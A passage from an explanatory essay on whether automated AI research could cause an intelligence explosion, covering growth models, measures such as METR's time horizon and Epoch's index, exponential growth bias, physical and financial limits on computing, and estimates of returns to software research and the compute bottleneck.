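The last figure means that an endless series of doublings finishes in under eight years, which may look odd. The doublings take 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 years and so on, and these times shrink fast enough to have a finite total of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years before rounding.

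At r = 0.7, A still grows by more each year than it did the year before, but its percentage growth keeps falling. A thousandfold improvement takes three times as long as it would with exponential growth.

Three doublings take 3.7 years at r = 0.7, three years at r = 1 and 2.6 years at r = 1.2. Someone with rough data from the first few years could easily mistake one case for another, although the curve for r = 1.2 eventually approaches a vertical line.

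Whether growth speeds up depends on r alone, but how quickly it does so depends on β as well. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the endless series takes about 15 years. This version is also more realistic. With β = 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ to be 1.2, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, and Jones's model rules that out. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at exactly the same point.)

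The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of the work it is good at until those parts have little room left to improve. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double. Acceleration this year would therefore not prove that acceleration will continue.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes AI capability would become infinite. In the example with r = 1.2, the 20th doubling would take 26 days, the 30th less than a week and the 60th about two and a half hours. Well before then, developers would run short of something, such as chips, electricity, data or time to run experiments.

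The formula can still be useful. Biologists use exponential growth to describe bacteria in a dish, although the bacteria will run out of food. Similarly, hyperbolic growth could describe AI progress well for a while and then fail. In the example, A has improved a thousandfold by the end of the sixth year, almost two years before it would supposedly become infinite.

In the simple model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the model's formula and need not hold for self-improvement. If the formula were changed slightly, so that progress depended on A · log A rather than on a power of A, the growth rate would keep rising forever, but A would be finite at every date. AI capability would also stay finite at every date if it grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after that, and so on, though a reader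 of the economics papers might mistake this pattern for hyperbolic growth.

Ord concedes that only a narrow range of formulas gives such growth in smooth mathematical models like these. His more important point is that real self-improvement happens in cycles rather than smoothly. Developers or AI systems build a better system, then use it to build the next. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time.

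Suppose each cycle adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Every step adds a finite amount, and if cycles have a fixed length, only a finite number fit into any period, so capability can't reach infinity by any date. But if an economist models the same rule as continuous growth, capability reaches infinity within the length of a single cycle.

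To reach infinity in a finite time, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero quickly. Cycles of one year, six months, three months and so on would shrink fast enough, because they add up to two years. Cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total has no limit. If the cycles shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and even adding 1 each time would be enough.

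Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten cycles to almost nothing. Some cycles, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, can already take seconds, but he expects the gains from those to run out soon if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. At first AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again but at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off.

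How reassuring Ord's argument is depends on what people fear. It makes an intelligence explosion very unlikely in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense of infinite capabilities, but leaves self-sustaining acceleration entirely possible. Ord also points out that even a change that didn't alter the shape of the curve could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

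Ord's argument also implies that an explosion would be harder to detect. Whether growth is heading for infinity depends on the whole future of the process, so a few years of measurements can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

### Why the choice of measure matters

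The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure of a player's strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent.

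The two best-known measures of general AI progress differ in much the same way. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), lists how it has grown:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
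| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's more recent estimate is about four months.

These figures don't fit well with Ge and colleagues' claim that the inflection point had passed by February 2026. After that point, each period should add less than the one before. Yet the horizon rose by a little over five hours between the 2024 and 2025 models and by about six more in the first months of 2026. But a couple of models are too few to settle the question, and the trend could still level off.

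METR's tests may not be able to show whether it does. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Clark mentions a forecast by METR's Ajeya Cotra that horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 would not be unreasonable. METR would need longer tasks to test that forecast.

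The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many different tests into one score. Epoch AI's pages on the index, including *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), list a best score of 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. Recent progress on this measure has been roughly linear, with the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

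That straight line depends on exponential growth in the inputs to AI. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume the same for each doubling of software efficiency. They also cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year and that efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Together these would add about 17 points a year, not far from the actual 14, though their data on computing power since 2024 are uncertain, so the match may be partly luck. If the inputs stopped growing exponentially, the line should flatten.

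Treating either measure as capability itself is therefore a mistake. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a trend that doubles every seven months and concludes that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". The number on that scale does more than triple, but a model that can complete a six-hour task isn't obviously three times as capable as one that can complete a two-hour task, and a year's progress on Epoch's index is just 14 points. Cunningham and colleagues warn that both measures have flaws.

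The time horizon could even become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. Ord compares it to the average time that a machine runs before it fails. If the machine stops failing, that time becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen from, say, 99.9% to 100%. An AI model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

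Changing the scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't always make an infinite quantity finite. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore argues that the test for whether growth is heading for infinity is the same on many scales, but the test for whether it is faster than exponential often depends on the scale. A news report that AI progress has become "faster than exponential" means little unless it also gives the measure.

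### Whether people underestimate exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast compounding makes things grow. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and found it in topics as different as pollution and retirement savings. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, asked 455 Americans to guess, without a calculator, how much $1 in a bank would grow to at a fixed annual return. At 10% a year, 61% underestimated the balance after 20 years and 79% underestimated it after 40. At 50% a year, 98% underestimated the balance after 20 years and everyone underestimated it after 40. The typical guess for 20 years at 50% was around $40, while the correct answer is about $3,325.

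Even people who know about exponential growth bias can make mistakes. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) asks readers whether they would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and puts the penny's final value at more than $184 billion. The correct value is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

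Commentators often use this bias to explain why people underrate AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness", and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* claims that people extrapolate in straight lines. Neither tests whether people actually think about AI this way.

In September 2017, Meikle tried to test this by asking 213 people when computers would be able to do various things, some of which computers had already done. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, though a program called Libratus had beaten four of them earlier that year. The median for beating a human at matching images was also 2020, though a computer had done that in 2015. So people did underestimate AI, but they may have just missed the news, so their answers don't show whether they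 understood compounding.

He predicted that the bias would lead the public to expect advanced AI later than experts do, but his next study found the opposite. Members of the public gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, compared with 2045 for the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the public answered about five years after those experts and had seen more progress by then. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that ordinary people are unusually bad at foreseeing where AI is going.

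Meikle returned to the question with Bryan Bonner in two experiments with several hundred Americans, published as *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to the University of Kansas, people tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and they rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding suggests that misjudging growth is only part of the problem. A person can accept that AI will improve very quickly and still refuse to believe that it will take her job, because she doesn't want it to.

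The bias is harder to show with AI than with a bank account. A saver knows the interest rate and what a dollar is, so there is a right answer to compare with her guess. With AI, the right answer depends on the measure. A straight-line projection from late 2024 would have been quite accurate for the Epoch index but far too low for METR's time horizon. Researchers could show the two sets of figures to different groups and ask both what AI will be able to do in three years. If the bias matters, the group that sees the time horizons should be the one whose forecasts turn out too low.

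The bias is also a poor explanation for the fears in the polls, since it should make people too calm. About half of the adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey expected superhuman AI within five years, which suggests they did not expect slow and steady progress.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an exponential trend will continue. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the seven-month doubling to 2030 and projects AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The projection also depends on nothing slowing the doubling before 2030.

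## Physical limits on computing power

The laws of physics set ultimate limits on computing power, and what people can build in a given year sets practical ones. The ultimate limits are far off, since chips of today's type could probably become a couple of hundred times more efficient. The practical limits are much closer. AI companies already run short of chips at times, and shortages of electricity or money could slow growth before 2030.

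### Ultimate limits

Landauer's bound is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information, a single 0 or 1. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961:

minimum energy = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit could be 0 or 1 before the computer erases it and is always 0 afterwards, so erasing it loses information. Thermodynamics requires disorder to increase somewhere else to compensate, and the increase takes the form of heat.

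*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how close today's type of chip could get to the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. By its figures, Nvidia's H100 AI chip uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for one 16-bit calculation, or about 250 million times that minimum. Much of the gap will never close, because each calculation erases many bits and storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, probably more than they use to switch the transistors.

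Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each of these quantities and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. AI chips have been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

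That limit applies to only one kind of chip. The estimate leaves out chips that compute with light instead of electric charge, as well as reversible chips, which would recover most of their energy instead of turning it into heat. A computer that never erased information would not be subject to Landauer's bound, though Ho and colleagues say reversible designs are very hard to build.

The speed of light sets another limit. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal therefore takes at least 6,000 cycles to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. The delay hardly matters when chips work independently, but it matters more when they train a model together, because they have to keep exchanging results.

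### The 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether companies could keep roughly quadrupling the computing power they use to train a leading model each year. By comparison, mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest. The paper considered four possible constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and signal delays during training. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030.

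The forecast has held up fairly well so far. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had as much computing power as 100,000 H100s. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected its successor, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. It estimated that the computing power of the largest data centre was growing about 3.3-fold a year, though the data were also consistent with anything from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. It didn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, after which growth would return to the trend. But a bigger data centre doesn't guarantee a bigger training run, because the owner may use it for several jobs at once.

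Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later argued that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing at their existing rates until 2030. It listed a change of mood among investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Most of the figures in this debate come from Epoch AI, so an error in its methods would affect much of the evidence.

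### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, with about 946 MW, was the largest in September. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the record power need for an AI supercomputer rose from 13 MW in January 2019 to 280 MW in mid-2025. The power needs of leading machines doubled about every 13 months, though the first and last records alone give a slower rate of about 17 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that growth has since sped up, with the record doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

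Suppose that the largest site has 946 MW in September 2026 and its power keeps doubling every year. After five doublings it would need 32 times as much, or about 30 gigawatts (GW), in September 2031. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Power of the largest site in September 2031 | Share of average US electricity supply (about 500 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 11 GW | 2% |
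| 12 months | 30 GW | 6% |
| 10 months | 61 GW | 12% |

Thirty gigawatts is close to the average electricity consumption of the United Kingdom and more than the Three Gorges Dam in China, the world's largest power station, can produce. Cooling would add to the total. The United States could generate that much extra electricity within five years if it built power stations much faster than it has in recent decades. Delivering it all to one place would be harder. The owner would probably have to build dozens of large gas plants or reactors beside the site, or train models across several sites instead.

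Companies have begun to generate their own power. Colossus 1 relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply it. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed sites, of several gigawatts each, plan to build and run their own power supply off the grid. Training across several sites is still uncommon, and companies have so far demonstrated it only at a smaller scale than the leading training runs.

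Epoch AI has expected electricity to be the first constraint. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* covers its April 2025 forecast that companies would probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030, when the leading machine would need 9 GW. Longterm Wiki reproduces a later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a power industry research institute, that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 GW at the time.

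The chip analyst Dylan Patel disagrees. He thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and a better grid, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. If so, even a 16 GW training run would need less than a year's new supply. Even if he is right about the national total, he may underestimate local resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and polls later that year found opposition growing.

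### Chips and memory

Patel expects chips and memory to be the main constraints by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. That is well below the fourfold yearly growth in the computing power used for the training runs that Epoch AI studied in 2024.

Leading AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so much faster growth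 in supply would require dramatic economic changes.

Some shortages have already begun. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, and paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He argues that many delays the press blames on nervous investors are caused by shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers.

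But manufacturers can respond quickly when they have spare capacity and a better design. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly by switching to more powerful chips. Companies also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The extra capacity helps companies serve customers and run AI systems that do research, but it doesn't necessarily speed up training.

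### Money

The Information presents capital as the main constraint. It cites Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 30 GW site in the example would cost $1.5 trillion. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of $200 billion for a 9 GW machine implies less than half that price per gigawatt, but the site would still cost more than $600 billion.

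Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The big technology companies that build most of the data centres have paid for much of this growth from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that, in the third quarter, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending at the same rate.

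Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. Companies with fast-growing revenue can usually find lenders.

Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits investment in AI computing more than lenders' willingness to lend does. Investment in AI computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. If the share doubled every year, it would reach 45% in five years, which is hardly possible unless AI also makes the rest of the economy grow very fast. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit, which they call "run out of GDP", among the best arguments against self-sustaining acceleration.

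### Training data and training time

Of the possible constraints, data has the weakest evidence for or against it, because companies publish little about what they use. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of how much AI companies spend on data, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate its growth rate or when it will run short.

They cite a 2025 argument by Beren Millidge that most of the apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data. If he is right, AI systems that do research might write better code and still get stuck for lack of good training data. Better filtering of existing text, for example, is mostly a one-time gain. But a 2024 analysis that they also cite found that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data, in which case data should not run short.

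Much of the newer training data consists of tasks, such as programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. Companies can produce more of these tasks, and AI systems could help design them. This approach should work better for mathematics and software than for skills such as judging which research questions are worth asking, because nobody can check those judgments quickly.

Training time is a constraint because a model learns in a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Adding chips lets a company do more work within each step, but the chips must then wait for signals from one another. Past some number, extra chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

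Epoch AI calls this the latency wall. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI study, training runs on current hardware lose efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations and hit the wall at about 2 × 10³¹. The run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 falls between these two sizes. If training runs grew fourfold a year and reached that size in 2030, they would start to lose efficiency around 2028 and hit the wall in 2033 or 2034. Developers could delay this by processing more data in each step, so that training needs fewer steps, or by building hardware with shorter delays. They could also train for longer, but each generation of models would then take longer to arrive.

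### How much a slowdown would matter

If computing power grew half as fast, AI capability, as measured by METR's time horizon, might also grow half as fast, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Companies improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power, so a slowdown would slow the growth of both factors.

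Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of training differs. Time horizons rose with the computing power used in training at a roughly constant rate, as the model predicts, though the rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't regard results from two families as decisive.

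They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, which implied slower growth in computing power after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

These dates are already outdated. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a working month (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027, well before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans.

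The recent speed-up also counts against the model. If horizons grow in proportion to computing power, computing power should have grown much faster when their doubling time fell from seven months to four, but sales of AI chips show no such acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic may have increased their own computing power faster than the world did, but better training methods probably helped too.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Under that assumption, millions of AI researchers would add nothing without more chips for their experiments. Their model therefore can't show that a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that software alone can't cause one. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in 2026 that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule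 out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether AI could loosen the limits

AI could loosen every one of these limits, but mostly only as fast as construction allows. Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves plenty of room for AI to design more efficient chips. But a new design doesn't improve the chips already in use, and factories have to make the new ones. If the design needs new manufacturing machines, the wait could be far longer. Toby Ord thinks replacing the most advanced of these machines takes decades.

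Data centres are quicker to build. Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can go from empty land to operation in two years or less. AI could shorten this by planning the work, finding suppliers or eventually running robots on the site, but manufacturers would first need factories and parts to make the robots. AI could also earn money to buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop.

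Two years is short for heavy industry but long compared with an intelligence explosion. If a year's progress took five weeks, as in Chan and colleagues' scenario, a data centre ordered at the start would open after some 20 years' worth of progress. A very fast explosion would therefore have to run almost entirely on chips that existed when it began, and software research may or may not be able to get that far on fixed hardware. A slower acceleration, over five or ten years, would leave time for AI to help build several generations of chips and power plants.

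### Why the limits don't stop AI at the human level

None of these limits is tied to human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. One gigawatt could power 50 million brains. Engineers may never match the brain's efficiency, but they don't need to, because they can use far more power than a brain does.

Practical limits would also slow growth more often than stop it. Since 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year and its electricity supply about 2.3-fold, so computing power per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year. If the site's electricity supply stopped growing but the owner kept replacing old chips with new ones at that rate of improvement, its computing power would still double about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's Law. This would be a severe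 slowdown for the AI industry, but it would still multiply the site's computing power by more than 30 over ten years.

Growth could level off before AI reaches the human level in some important skill, if the remaining progress needed far more computing power than anyone can afford. But if AI does become as good as expert researchers, a shortage of new chips will not undo that. Chan and colleagues think one company could then run millions of AI researchers on its existing computers, and those AI researchers would keep working even if nobody built another data centre.

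## Algorithmic limits on AI research

A very fast intelligence explosion would have to come almost entirely from better software, because factories and data centres take too long to build. Whether software could go that far depends mainly on how quickly better algorithms get harder to find, and on how much researchers can achieve without more computing power for experiments. Nobody has measured either well, and published estimates disagree on whether progress would speed itself up or peter out.

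### Diminishing returns

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared research effort with its results in several industries and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, they measured results by productivity, the output that extra workers and machines don't explain. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.27 for r, the return to research effort, and Bloom's own method gives 0.32. In the simple model, fully automated research speeds itself up only if r is above 1, so a software-only explosion would be impossible if AI software behaved like the rest of the economy.

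*Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI (2024), refitted Bloom's figures and got a similar r of about 0.25. But it also found that the figures are only weak evidence that research effort affects productivity at all. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that nobody can separate how much extra researchers help from how much harder ideas get. For that purpose, 67 years of data are about as informative as three. The problem may be Bloom's measure of effort, which divides spending on intellectual property by the average pay of men with at least four years of college.

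François Chollet similarly objects that science has needed exponentially growing effort to sustain roughly steady progress. The best reply is that automated research would supply growing effort, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether that effort would grow fast enough depends on r.

The answer also depends on what Chollet means by "steady." If efficiency rose by the same amount each year while effort grew exponentially, r would be close to zero and he would be right. If efficiency rises by the same percentage each year, as it roughly has for AI software, r could be above or below 1, so his observation can't settle the question without numbers for AI.

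### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software, and most of the later debate builds on their estimates. The table shows four of these estimates. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r (median) | r (90% range) |
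|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each is estimated from a single observation, the total improvement over the period. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject, so a student with one paper counts as much as someone who published throughout a career. They derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining Moore's Law with a one-sentence claim in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They warn that there is too little data to check whether the underlying model fits.

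They had much better data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. From 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably below 1. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day, so the estimate reflects returns to experiments more than returns to human thought.

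The Stockfish case also shows that a common shortcut for estimating r can be far off. The shortcut divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, about three times the careful estimate. The shortcut works only when effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time. Researchers still use it for AI because they lack the data for anything better.

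Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied these numbers to AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave most weight to the computer vision figure of 1.4, since it is closest to modern AI, and then adjusted it:

- They raised it by up to a factor of two because better training algorithms combine with other gains, such as better prompting and methods that let a model think faster.
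- They raised it by up to another factor of two because new abilities are worth more than doing the same things cheaply.
- They lowered it, for a world in which computing power stops growing, because much past progress may have depended on having more of it each year.

The first two adjustments gave a range of about 1 to 4, and the third lowered it to about 0.5 to 2. The directions of the adjustments are reasonable, but their sizes are guesses, and each is larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1. We therefore can't tell from the evidence which side of the threshold we are on.

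A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), gives about a 60% chance of software alone compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

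### Fast progress when r is below 1

Even if r is below 1, automating research could bring a temporary burst of progress. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. (The figure was 23% in the earlier worked example because that example fixed β at 1, whereas this one assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress.) After 300 days, software is 32 times as efficient as at the start.

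Efficiency would have doubled about five and a half times by the end of the year. If it had previously been tripling every year, that would be about three and a half years of software progress in one. Forethought counts the same gain as roughly one year of progress because it compares the gain with progress from everything that improves AI today, including more and better chips. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one could be alarmed or reassured depending on which it is.

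The result also depends heavily on the starting speed. Forethought's rough estimate is a doubling time of "a month or two", down from about six months in 2025. If the first doubling took two months, the year would bring about 2.4 years of software progress instead of 3.5. An r of 0.7 rules out runaway growth, but software could still advance much too fast for regulators over a year.

### The compute bottleneck

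AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait to run their tests. This compute bottleneck is probably the strongest argument against a software-only intelligence explosion.

How tight the bottleneck is depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers. Suppose that both inputs start out equally important and computing power stays fixed. Adding researchers then raises research effort as follows:

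| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2 times | 32 times | 330 times |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 2 times | 1,000 times | 320,000 times |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ is above 1, the compute bottleneck eventually stops mattering, and an explosion again depends on whether r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

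They estimated σ at 2.58 from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using much more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other well.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They supposed that a company learns most about how to build its next big model from experiments of nearly that size. They therefore measured a company's research computing power by how many training runs as large as its main models it could handle, rather than by the raw amount. By that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Companies still didn't replace experiments with people, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10.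 A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 data points, one for each company in each year, support both an easily avoided bottleneck and an absolute one. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research used a third as much computing power as its training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected. If it changed, both could be wrong, especially the one that implies an absolute bottleneck, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never varies in the data. The ratio is also not well established. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's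 research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

A more basic problem is that no company has ever had a thousand times as many researchers per chip as its rivals. The data cover how companies responded to gradual changes in prices, and an intelligence explosion would take companies far outside that range. Thought may replace experiments quite well at first, when researchers can still eliminate careless ones, but hardly at all later.

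Forethought lists several ways AI systems doing research might get around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a training run the size of GPT-3's might one day fit on a laptop. Researchers can also predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Millions of AI systems could also check every experiment for bugs, stop it once the answer was clear and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to.

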